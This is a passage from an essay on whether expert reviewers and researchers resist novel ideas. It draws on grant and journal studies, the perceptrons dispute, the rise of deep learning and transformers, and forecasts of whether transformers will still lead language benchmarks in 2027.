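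The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth, and among the more ordinary proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score. This result is less certain than the one about expertise, because nobody can assign novelty at random. Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for the topic, the applicant's record and other differences, and they had the necessary data for only 689 of the 2,130 evaluations, or roughly 50 proposals with about 14 evaluators each. They also had no measure of how good the proposals were, so they couldn't rule out that very novel ideas deserve lower scores on average.

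The choice of evaluators mattered, though. If only the experts closest to each proposal had ranked it, its position would have changed by 32 places on average. Two random rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places.

### Evaluators who know the applicants

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were biased towards projects in their own area, but also better informed about them. The benefit of their knowledge was at least as large as the harm from their bias, so replacing them with impartial outsiders could have lowered the quality of the research the NIH funded.

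To separate bias from knowledge, Li compared applicants cited by permanent committee members with applicants cited by temporary ones. Suppose two reviewers have cited each of two applicants. One applicant's reviewers are both permanent members, who have more influence on the committee, and the other's are both temporary. The appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* reports that such applicants are statistically similar in quality, so if the one with permanent connections wins more often, influence is a likelier reason than merit. The method depends on how well citations to later work measure quality, which is doubtful for ideas whose value takes decades to become clear.

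Li found that closeness helped applicants, while Boudreau and colleagues found that it hurt them and suggest several possible reasons for the difference. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed them in committee, whereas the medical school's evaluators worked alone on anonymous proposals. People may well judge ideas in their own field strictly but still favor the colleagues who hold them. An unfamiliar idea from an unknown applicant would then lose out at the NIH mainly because the applicant had no colleagues on the committee.

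Discussion can also hurt a proposal that divides opinion. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators scored research projects, saw other evaluators' scores and could then change their own. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing critical ones than to raise it after seeing better ones, whether the other scores came from people in a similar field or a distant one. A divisive proposal would therefore tend to lose points in a discussion, even if it had as many supporters as critics.

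### Are journals kinder to novelty?

Journal editors seem to favor novel work. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. It classed a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals rarely cited together. Journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the average acceptance rate was 32 percent.

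The preference for novelty came more from editors than from outside reviewers, whose recommendations hardly depended on it. Among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often, and at the biology journal *Cell* 18 points more often. Conventional references also helped. Manuscripts whose typical combination of cited journals was very common had a 19.9-point advantage over those whose typical combination was rare. The most successful papers generally had a few unusual combinations in an otherwise familiar reference list.

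The study's main weakness is missing data on rejected manuscripts. For most manuscripts, Teplitskiy and colleagues could measure novelty only if some journal eventually published them, and they lacked about half of those that *Cell* had rejected. Such gaps could make a journal seem to favor novel work when it doesn't. Suppose a journal receives 100 novel and 100 ordinary papers and accepts 30 of each. If 50 of the rejected ordinary papers later appear elsewhere but only 35 of the rejected novel ones do, a researcher who sees only published papers will calculate acceptance rates of 38 percent for ordinary work and 46 percent for novel work. Teplitskiy and colleagues got consistent results from a smaller set of original *Cell* manuscripts, which makes a large error less likely, at least at that journal.

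In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang and Veugelers found that novel papers typically appear in less prestigious journals than expected and take longer to win recognition. They also get significantly more citations in other fields but not in their own, as one would expect if experts in those papers' own fields were slow to appreciate them. However, a study of published papers can't show whether prestigious journals rejected the novel ones or whether their authors never submitted them there.

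Grant evaluators may also have a good reason to be stricter than editors. Teplitskiy and colleagues favour an explanation in which even unbiased evaluators reject surprising ideas as proposals but welcome them as finished work. An idea is surprising only if people doubt it at first. Suppose evaluators give a surprising idea a 10 percent chance of being right and a safe project a 60 percent chance, but think the surprising idea would be worth five times as much if right. If the safe project's success is worth 1, the expected values are 0.5 and 0.6, so they fund the safe project. If an experiment then raises the surprising idea's chance to 80 percent, its expected value rises to 4, and editors would be right to publish it even though the evaluators were right not to fund it.

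### Planck's principle

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die" and a generation grows up knowing it from the start, rather than because the opponents are convinced. If this claim, called Planck's principle, is right, any challenger to the transformer would have to wait a long time for acceptance, since most of the people who would have to change their minds are still young.

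David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether older scientists are slower to accept new ideas in *Planck's Principle* (1978), by looking at when British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Older scientists were somewhat more likely to hold out, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation. Peter Messeri found in 1988 that older geologists had accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones. So age seems to matter little, although both studies are about theories that turned out to be right and gained overwhelming evidence within decades. Scientists may find it easier to resist a smaller idea, because ignoring it has fewer consequences for them.

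Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested the principle on such everyday science. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and compared the 3,076 small research fields these scientists had worked in with similar fields whose eminent scientists had lived. Relative to the comparison fields, papers by a scientist's former collaborators fell by about 21 percent after the death, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent.

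Most of the additional papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the field before. They worked on the field's central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and many of their papers were unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1 percent for citations rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

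The newcomers published no more in total after a star died than before, so their contributions to the star's field replaced work they would have done in another. The results therefore don't show that science as a whole had been losing good work while the stars were alive. The new papers changed the direction of the field, generally without overturning what the star had believed.

### Obstruction or reluctance?

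Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars kept outsiders away by rejecting their papers and grant applications. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH funding panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited a journal. Those six stars were too few to have produced the overall result.

Outsiders may instead have stayed away by choice. In fields whose star had an above-average citation record, the number of papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 percent after the star's death. In the other fields it rose by about 4 percent, which could be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a very eminent scientist deters people even if that scientist does nothing to stop them. A young researcher who expects the star to answer a question first, and better, has good reason to work on something else.

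The stars' collaborators may have obstructed newcomers to some extent. Growth tended to be weaker in fields where more of a star's collaborators sat on funding panels or wrote journal editorials, but some of these differences could be due to chance, and the fields may have differed in other ways. A closed group of researchers can also deter people without rejecting anyone. In an article from the American Economic Association, Li gives the example of a student who sees that a field is "very clubby" and decides not to enter it.

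The two explanations call for different remedies. A funder can change the panels if they reject good work by outsiders. But if outsiders never apply, fairer panels won't help much, and the problem won't appear in the rejection statistics. The funder would have to set money aside for newcomers or invite them to apply.

### How much does an AI conference decision owe to chance?

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and one of the largest, NeurIPS, has twice measured how consistent its decisions are. In 2014, programme chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about 26 percent of them.

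That sounds tolerable until one considers how few papers the conference accepts. If each committee accepts a share $a$ of the papers and they disagree on a share $d$, then the chance that one committee rejects a paper the other has accepted is

$$\frac{d}{2a} = \frac{0.26}{2 \times 0.225} \approx 0.58$$

A second committee would have rejected more than half of the accepted papers. If both committees had chosen papers at random, the figure would have been 78 percent. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, after the number of submissions had grown about fivefold. The committees disagreed on 23 percent of them, and a second committee would again have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

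Cortes and Lawrence followed up the 2014 papers in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). For rejected papers, the reviewers' scores correlated with the number of citations seven years later, but for accepted papers they did not. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

Inconsistent reviewing affects papers on transformers as well as papers on their rivals, so it isn't the same as bias. But it may hurt some researchers more than others. A large laboratory can release its model despite a rejection, while a student with one unusual idea may need the paper to get a job.

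### The rejection of Mamba

In January 2024 another leading conference, ICLR, rejected Gu and Dao's paper introducing Mamba, the linear-time model described at the beginning. The decision surprised many researchers because the design was already famous. Later that year the paper won an award at a different conference.

In the public reviews, two reviewers gave the paper 8 out of 10, one gave it 6 and one gave it 3. The area chair, who made the recommendation, stressed two shortcomings. The paper had no results on Long Range Arena, a set of tests with long inputs that researchers usually ran on state-space models. It also relied heavily on perplexity, a measure of prediction error that doesn't always reflect how useful a model will be.

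Neither reason looks like prejudice in favour of transformers. Reviewers asked for Long Range Arena results because the test was customary in Mamba's own research tradition, and their complaint about perplexity was partly right, since a good average can hide poor recall, as it did with Mamba-3. But Gu and Dao had also tested Mamba on standard language tasks, and the missing results were a poor reason to reject such an important paper. Reviewers' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones, since someone who finds an idea implausible can usually find a missing experiment to criticise.

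Famous rejections like this are weak evidence of bias, because people hear only about the ones that later look foolish. Suppose authors submit 20 important papers on new architectures. If fair but inconsistent reviewers reject each with a probability of 25 percent, and biased reviewers with a probability of 50 percent, the chances of at least one embarrassing rejection are

$$1-0.75^{20} \approx 0.997 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1-0.5^{20} \approx 0.999999$$

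An embarrassing rejection is almost certain whether or not the reviewers are biased, so seeing one is almost no evidence of bias. If somebody had picked one of the 20 papers beforehand, its rejection would be modest evidence of bias, because biased reviewers would be twice as likely to reject it. It would be better still to compare how often reviewers reject the 20 papers with how often they reject equally good papers on transformers.

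Teplitskiy and colleagues give an example from physics, where *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, as too far removed from reality. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2014) tracked papers submitted to three elite medical journals and found that editors and reviewers generally made good decisions. Yet the journals had rejected the 14 papers that went on to receive the most citations. This could reflect a bias against unusual ideas, but it could also reflect the difficulty of predicting which papers will be cited most.

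### What training teaches an expert to notice

Training could affect experts' judgement even when they have no wish to protect a reputation. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts see more in work close to their own, including more of its faults. A transformer specialist who reads a paper on a new kind of attention may spot at once that the baseline's learning rate is too low, but miss an equally serious mistake in a paper on state-space models. Familiar work would then look worse than unfamiliar work, and experts would wrongly accept challengers more often than they wrongly rejected them.

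Experts may also ask the wrong questions about unfamiliar work, even when they know what to ask about familiar work. Transformer specialists rarely have to ask whether a model has kept an arbitrary detail from the start of a text, but this is one of the most important questions about a model with a fixed-size memory. MiniMax had a similar problem when the standard tests missed the main weakness of its early hybrid. An expert who asks the wrong questions can also reject a good design, for example by requiring it to win on tests that researchers chose because transformers do well on them.

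Boudreau and colleagues attribute the low scores for very novel proposals to this second problem, in which experts misconstrue new ideas because they interpret them with knowledge that no longer applies. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern of scores and did not observe how evaluators reached their decisions. It also doesn't explain why experts would mostly underrate the new ideas they misunderstand, when they could just as well overrate them.

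### From biomedicine to AI

The finding that experts are stricter about their own specialty probably applies to AI researchers too, since it doesn't seem specific to medicine. The penalty for novelty is most relevant when a laboratory decides whether to pay for a large training run, because it must decide before seeing the result, as a grant funder does. But the laboratory can run a small experiment first, whereas the medical evaluators had only a written proposal of about six pages. Colleagues in a laboratory also know who is proposing what, so Li's finding that evaluators favour their own area may apply there more than the results from anonymous proposals.

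Conferences are closer to journals because both judge finished work, but the preference for novelty that Teplitskiy and colleagues found may not extend to architectures. They measured novelty by unusual combinations of cited journals. A paper on a radically new neural network could cite the same few AI conferences as a paper on a minor change to attention, and so count as conventional.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates research in a few large teams. Developing leading AI models looks more like particle physics than like the small biology laboratories they studied. An outsider with a new architecture may be held back more by the cost of computing than by fear of a famous rival.

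None of these studies measured how AI researchers judge unfamiliar architectures, but a conference could do so fairly easily. It would remove the authors' names from each architecture paper and assign it at random to some reviewers who work on transformers and some who work on recurrent models. If the transformer specialists scored recurrent designs lower than the other reviewers did, the organisers would have to wait a few years and see which designs held up in independent tests to find out which group was right.

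## What happened when earlier challengers won?

It is too early to know whether most of today's doubts about new architectures are right, but some older disputes have ended. Neural networks, the family that includes transformers and nearly all their rivals, were outsiders in AI for much of the time between the late 1960s and 2012. A few years after they won, the transformer displaced another neural network, the LSTM. Hindsight makes it easy to call the doubters foolish, so it matters what they could have known at the time.

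### The perceptrons dispute

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned to classify simple patterns from examples. The US Navy funded and publicised the work, and one newspaper called the machine a "Frankenstein Monster" in a headline. Rosenblatt's main opponent was Marvin Minsky, a former schoolmate who favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what perceptrons couldn't do. In the popular account, the book ended neural network research for more than a decade.

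Mikel Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found a more complicated history. The best-known limitation concerns the "exclusive-or" function, which should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. To compute exclusive-or, it would need weights that satisfy

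$$w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad 0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

The first two conditions imply that $w_1 + w_2$ is greater than $2\theta$. Since $\theta$ isn't negative, the sum is also greater than $\theta$, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so no training method can find the right ones.

One "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the total. If each input has a weight of 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output stays off. J. K. Hawkins described both the problem and this kind of solution in a 1961 review, but researchers lacked a reliable way to train the hidden units.

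Minsky and Papert proved, for example, that a perceptron can tell whether the number of active points on a grid is odd only if at least one of its units is connected to every point. Ordinary computer programs do this easily. The proofs are correct, but they cover only machines with a single layer of adjustable connections. Minsky and Papert offered only an intuition that extending these machines to several layers would be "sterile".

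The 1969 book *Perceptrons* can't have caused the decline of neural network research by itself, because it came too late. Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962, including how to train several layers. By the mid-1960s, Bernard Widrow's group was moving from neural networks to signal processing, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute was turning to a robot based on symbolic AI. Because both groups had wanted neural networks to work, their departure is better evidence that the difficulties were real than anything their opponents said.

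The opponents also had an interest in the outcome. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines", and Papert later admitted that some hostility lay behind the book. Such motives could easily have influenced an intuition about machines that nobody had managed to train, though they can't make a proof wrong. Exaggeration wasn't limited to one side. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, though he denied having said it.

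Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, concludes that people read the proofs as the end of neural networks because symbolic AI had gained money and authority. His method makes this sort of conclusion likely, since it assumes that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute. In this case he seems at least partly right, because the proofs don't imply what people took from them. For example, *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter of university course notes, explains that in 1969 nobody knew an efficient way to train networks with several layers, and many people concluded that none existed.

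According to the same notes, these misreadings delayed progress by more than a decade, which is hard to verify. In the 1980s researchers popularised backpropagation, a method that calculates how changing each weight in every layer would affect the error. If they had done so in 1970, they would have had to run it on slower computers.

### Were the doubters of the 2000s wrong?

Backpropagation revived interest in neural networks, but by the 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred other methods, such as support vector machines. These look for the boundary that separates two groups of examples by the widest margin, and their training reliably finds the best solution for the chosen settings. Deep networks, which have many layers, had no such guarantee. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) reports that researchers widely thought deep networks took too much computation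 and lacked theoretical elegance. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton recalled another common objection, that training would get stuck at a poor set of weights that no small change could improve.

The objection about computation was sound at the time. Dotan and Milli (2020) explain in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that deep learning usually needs a lot of data and computing power, and that other methods can do better with less. The leading image recognition contest of 2010, PASCAL VOC, supplied 19,737 images. Someone with that many images and an ordinary processor may well have been right to choose a support vector machine. The mistake was to treat neural networks' disadvantage as permanent. Graphics chips were getting faster, and the new ImageNet contest supplied 1.46 million images, 74 times as many as PASCAL VOC.

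The fear that training would get stuck was reasonable in theory, but most researchers could have tested it more thoroughly. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton report that getting stuck is rarely a problem in practice for large networks. Inelegance was the weakest objection, because how well people understand a method is a poor guide to its accuracy, and deep learning still has no complete theory.

Some people doubted the data as well as the networks. Jia Deng, who led the work on ImageNet, remembered critics asking why anyone would attempt thousands of kinds of objects when programs couldn't recognise even one kind well. Deep networks needed the examples that the larger problem provided, so the critics' assumption that a program has to master the small problem first didn't hold for them.

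### Why AlexNet persuaded people

The ImageNet contest asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and it counted as an error only if all five were wrong. Nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, when the best error rate was 25.8 percent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a deep network trained on graphics chips. Dotan and Milli give its error rate as 16.4 percent, about ten points below the runner-up's. AlexNet's inventors also reported 15.3 percent for a version trained on additional images, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks.

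The field changed its mind quickly, but a careful sceptic could have begun to reconsider a year sooner. Between May 2011 and September 2012, Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer vision contests with deep networks, and speech recognition had also produced promising results. Neither made nearly as much of an impression as the later win. The smaller contests may have looked like special cases, whereas the later win's large margin on a thousand categories was hard to explain away.

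Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet also changed what counted as success. After 2012, researchers increasingly judged methods by their accuracy when data and computation were plentiful, conditions that suit deep learning. The computation used for leading results had been doubling about every two years, but began doubling about every three and a half months. Deep learning's victory would have looked less complete if the field had cared more about energy use, privacy or results that a small university could afford to reproduce. Deep learning was also weaker at causal and logical reasoning.

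This is a good argument against saying deep learning was simply better, but it does less to weaken the result on images. The organisers had chosen the task and the measure before anyone entered a deep network, and the teams that lost to it had accepted both.

Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace shared tests of this kind to the late 1980s, when American government funders of AI began to demand measurable progress. A benchmark lets newcomers win without first convincing senior researchers that their approach makes sense. But Koch and Peterson also think benchmarks discourage exploration, because a new approach often scores badly at first.

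Researchers who lived through the change disagree about it. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 specialists in language processing. Some praised benchmarks for moving the field away from techniques that people liked for their elegance but performed poorly. Others regretted that funders had stopped supporting ideas that didn't do well immediately, citing the neglect of neural networks before 2011. Both groups may be right, because benchmarks probably prolonged that neglect while neural networks performed poorly and ended it quickly once they performed well.

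### Who moved after 2012?

Bao and colleagues studied how individual researchers responded. They identified 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers there until 2022. Over that period, the two conferences came to resemble ICLR, which LeCun, Bengio and others founded in 2013 for deep learning.

To measure persistence, Bao and colleagues used software that turns titles and abstracts into vectors and compares their meanings. For each year, they compared a researcher's new papers with an equal number drawn at random from the same person's earlier ones, repeated this 1,000 times and took the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity was about 0.41. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations among all papers at the same conference in the same year. In simplified form, their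 model is

$$\text{impact}_{it} = \beta_1 P_{it} + \beta_2 P_{it}\,\text{Post}_t + \text{controls} + \alpha_i + \gamma_t$$

$P_{it}$ is the persistence of researcher $i$ in year $t$, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. $\alpha_i$ controls for lasting differences between researchers, such as talent, so the model mainly compares the same person in different years. $\gamma_t$ controls for whatever affected everyone in a given year.

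Before 2013, persistence had almost no connection with impact. Afterwards, a rise of 0.1 in similarity went with a fall of 1.77 percentile points in citation impact, but also with about 0.28 more papers a year. For a researcher who publishes two papers a year, both at the 60th percentile, that rise would predict about 2.28 papers at the 58th percentile. The total, papers multiplied by percentile, would increase from 120 to about 133. Bao and colleagues found the same pattern, so persistence wasn't obviously a bad career choice.

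The penalty also took time to appear, staying close to zero from 2013 to 2015. It then grew unevenly, reaching 2.76 points per 0.1 of similarity in 2022, the only single year in which it was clearly distinguishable from zero. Researchers who waited two or three years to see whether deep learning would last apparently lost little.

Productive researchers moved less. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about 0.03 more similarity to their earlier work. People in large, long-standing teams also stayed closer to their earlier work. Bao and colleagues describe the slow movers as previously successful, but this is mostly true of how much they had published. Researchers whose earlier papers ranked ten percentile points higher had almost no more similarity (about 0.0015). The link with output may come partly from the measure, since five papers tend to represent a person's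 usual interests better than one does.

Several checks show how far the penalty depends on assumptions:

| Analysis | Change in impact for 0.1 more similarity after 2013 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | −1.8 points |
| Slightly different sample, used to study topics | −1.5 points |
| Same sample, ranking papers only against others on the same topic | −1.2 points |
| People who left the conferences keep their earlier impact | −1.9 points |
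| People who left have no impact at all | +0.5 points (could be chance) |

The comparison within topics matters most for the question of judgement. If persistent researchers had lost citations only because their subjects went out of fashion, the penalty should have vanished when they were compared with others in the same topic, but it shrank by only about a fifth. The assumption in the last row is extreme, since people who left still had some influence elsewhere, but it shows that the result depends on what became of them. Many did leave. The number of active researchers in the sample fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013, although part of that drop is automatic because the sample includes only people who had published by 2012.

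Bao and colleagues also formed 926 pairs of researchers who had looked alike before 2013 but later differed in how much they persisted. The more persistent researchers published 0.84 more papers a year. Their impact was about one percentile point lower, but a difference of that size could easily be chance, so this test doesn't confirm the penalty. The comparison is more intuitive than the main analysis but less sensitive, because it gives each person a single label for the whole decade.

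Even a firm result would describe researchers' behaviour, not their beliefs. A researcher might have been convinced by AlexNet but stayed with an old topic because retraining would have meant losing a year's worth of papers. Another might have thought deep learning was a fad but switched to it for the citations. High similarity between earlier and later work isn't necessarily a sign of resistance either, since someone who had worked on neural networks throughout would also score high. People whose earlier work was already closer to deep learning stayed with their topics slightly more than others did, and published more after 2013.

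Bao and colleagues suggest that a sudden shift can create openings for newcomers while established experts are still active, whereas the research on star scientists described earlier found such openings after a star's death. Their suggestion is plausible, but they followed only people who were in the field before 2013, so they didn't observe whether newcomers took advantage of these openings.

### How transformers replaced LSTMs

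The next change took about as long, but this time both the old and new methods were neural networks. When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in June 2017, the LSTM was the standard network for language. Gururaja and colleagues calculated that by 2021, 27 percent of the papers in the main archive of language processing research cited the transformer paper, and 46.7 percent cited BERT, a transformer that Google had released in 2018. No other paper had come close to BERT's share in a single year, though a citation doesn't prove that anyone used the model.

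The first evidence came from translation. On a standard English-to-German test, the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier result, from several models combined, was about 26.4. The transformer also needed less computation to train than most competitors.

LSTMs remained competitive after that. In 2018 Mia Xu Chen and colleagues at Google applied some of the training techniques introduced with the transformer to a recurrent translation model and narrowly beat the transformer, so there was respectable evidence that year for doubting that transformers were better at translation. A model combining the two architectures did better still, and in 2020 Google Translate was using a transformer to read sentences and a recurrent network to write the translation. The OpenAI system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 relied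 on an LSTM.

General language models provided stronger evidence for the transformer. In June 2018 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained the first GPT model to predict text and then adapted it to other tasks. When they replaced the transformer with an LSTM, the average score fell by 5.6 points. This was one of the few direct comparisons, though not an entirely fair one, because the LSTM had one layer and the transformer had twelve. BERT followed in October and raised the best score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, by 7.7 points to 80.5. Its developers had also changed the training method, so the gain couldn't be credited to the architecture alone.

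Most researchers therefore switched because of impressive systems, and careful measurements came later. They were right to switch: Gundlach and colleagues found in the controlled comparison described earlier that the transformer's advantage grows with computation. This also helps explain why small translation models had looked evenly matched.

Gururaja and colleagues heard a similar account of several such shifts. After an important paper, researchers rush to apply the new method to every task they can find, which one interviewee called "land grab stuff". When the easy results run out, they turn to the method's flaws, and eventually somebody finds a replacement. Many interviewees looked down on the early rush, but some pointed out that it shows where a method works and where it fails.

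Shared software made the latest rush larger. Researchers remembered spending most of their time rewriting other people's programs, and said that new students now need a few weeks to get started instead of six months. But trying something that the standard software doesn't support takes much more work. "Everybody collapses on this one approach", one complained. Another said that reviewers punish anyone who tries to break with the dominant method, though more interviewees blamed bad reviews on the field's growth and inexperienced reviewers. All the interviewees had stayed in the field and published, so the study leaves out people who left because nobody would accept their ideas.

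### The challengers people forget

AlexNet and the transformer are famous because they won. Studying only these cases leaves out the ideas that experts listened to but that produced little, so anyone who does this will conclude that experts should have listened sooner.

Capsule networks are a useful comparison because Hinton helped develop them too. An ordinary image network can recognise eyes and a mouth without keeping good track of how they fit together. In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton grouped artificial neurons into capsules, each of which represents a part of an object along with properties such as its position and angle. Capsules for parts then "vote" on which larger object they belong to. The idea attracted a lot of attention. The network had an error rate of only 0.25 percent on handwritten digits, but 10.6 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs on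 which the best ordinary networks were below 4 percent.

Sabour and colleagues acknowledged that this result was about as good as ordinary networks had achieved when researchers first tried them on CIFAR-10. That was a fair defence of a young design, and Hooker pointed out that the chips of the time didn't suit it. But capsule networks haven't replaced ordinary ones. Anyone who had learned from AlexNet to trust Hinton against the majority would have backed the wrong design. Hinton's reputation brought the unfamiliar idea more attention than its results alone would have.

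Other challengers had better results but still didn't last. In May 2017 Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a translation model based on convolution, the operation used in most image networks. It beat Google's LSTM system and ran much faster. The transformer overtook it a month later. A company that rebuilt its software around convolution that spring would have been right that LSTMs were on their way out, but would have had to pay for a second change almost immediately. In 2018 NeurIPS gave one of its best paper awards to neural ordinary differential equations, which replace a network's separate layers with one continuous process. Researchers have used them in science and to model irregular measurements, but most networks still use separate layers.

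Counting right and wrong predictions is a poor way to judge experts when most challengers fail. Suppose 50 new designs appear and three of them deserve to win. A sceptic who rejects all 50 is right 94 percent of the time. A more open-minded colleague who backs ten, including the three winners, is right only 86 percent of the time. If a trial costs $5 million and a winning design is worth $100 million, the colleague spends $50 million and gains $300 million, while the sceptic gains nothing. If each trial cost $50 million, the colleague would spend $500 million for the same gain, and the sceptic would do better.

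Nobody has a complete list of past challengers, so these numbers can only be hypothetical. The list would also change over time. In 1975, neural networks would have been among the failures, and capsule networks may yet return in some form. But neural networks came back with a new training method, faster chips and far more data, so a researcher who gave up on them in 1965 because all three were missing was not necessarily a bad judge.

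## Do researchers change their minds today?

The disputes over perceptrons, deep networks and LSTMs have ended, so historians can check who was right. Two researchers have set a date for checking who is right about the transformer. In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that a "Transformer-like model" would still have the best results on most language processing benchmarks at the start of 2027. The exact terms appear in *Is attention all you need?*, a page on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events.

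### Why Rush expected to lose

Rush made the bet because S4, a state-space model that preceded Mamba, was doing well on some tasks. He had also been preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and had concluded that their core was the same in every important way. By October 2022 he thought he would probably lose, as he told the linguist Potts in *Podcast episode* (2022).

Rush said the bet was as much about "the sociology of science" as about language processing, and his reasons had little to do with which design is better. A team that trains a very large model has to plan years ahead, gather the computing power and build the software, so it avoids major changes even if a better architecture exists. Chip makers then adapt their hardware to transformers because transformers work, which makes alternatives harder to try.

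So a person can expect the transformer to succeed and still doubt its merits. Suppose an expert sees a 50 percent chance that a better architecture is within reach, and a 20 percent chance that, if it is, anyone will find it and pay for a full-size model before the deadline. The expert should then give the transformer a 90 percent chance of staying ahead. Anyone who saw only that number would think the expert firmly believed in transformers.

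Rush's pessimism is also more credible because he was betting on the other side. His interests were mixed, though, since he worked at Hugging Face, a company best known for its library of transformer models, and he admitted to Potts that he might care too much about new models compared with engineering and scale.

### How the forecasts moved

In May 2024 will_aldred and elifland, two users of the forecasting site Metaculus, posed nearly the same question as the bet, under the title *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*. These are the forecasts on both sites:

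| Site | Date | Forecasters | Chance that transformers still lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | 13 | 72% |
| Metaculus | 2025 | 16 | 90% |
| Metaculus | apparently November 2025 | 20 | 98% |
| Manifold | August 2025 | 126 | 56% |
| Manifold | April 2026 | 129 | 64% |

All the numbers rise, but they should rise even if nobody learns anything, because less and less time is left for an upset. If an upset is equally likely in every month, and $P_0$ is the forecast with $t_0$ months to go, the forecast with $t$ months to go should be

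$$P(t) = P_0^{\,t/t_0}$$

By this calculation, the passing of time alone should have raised the Metaculus forecast from 72 percent in October 2024 to 86 percent at the end of 2025. The forecasters went above 86 percent during 2025, so they had apparently become more confident in transformers. On Manifold, the passing of time alone should have raised the price from 56 percent in August 2025 to about 74 percent by April 2026. It reached only 64 percent, so the traders had, if anything, become less sure. Both groups are small, so a few newcomers could have moved either number without anyone changing their mind.

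A larger group of 66 forecasters answered Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020). They gave a 94 percent chance that these architectures would still be state of the art in December 2025.

One Manifold trader who had bet against transformers explained selling that position. The trader expected researchers to mostly abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. Like Rush, the trader had changed a forecast of what researchers would do, which is little evidence of what they would find if they did search.

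### Is a hybrid "transformer-like"?

Manifold and Metaculus differ by about 30 points on almost the same question. Play money may explain part of the gap, since traders lose no real money by leaving a wrong price uncorrected. But hybrids have spread to several large developers since 2022, and the terms of the bet don't mention them.

Two forecasters can agree about the technology and still give different probabilities, because they disagree about whether hybrids count as transformer-like. Suppose both think there is a 60 percent chance that a hybrid leads on the final day and a 40 percent chance that an ordinary transformer does. The one who is certain that hybrids will count should say 100 percent. The one who thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that they will count should say 64 percent (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4), which is Manifold's latest price.

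Rush has clarified one case, mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of a model's feed-forward networks. A Manifold user who asked him about them reported that they count as long as the experts are transformers. When another user asked about Jamba, an early hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, only a fellow trader replied. Rush told Potts he would have to ask Frankle about diffusion models built from transformer parts.

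Other forecasting questions do define a transformer, but in incompatible ways. Kimi K3, the hybrid that uses full attention in only about a quarter of its layers, makes a good test:

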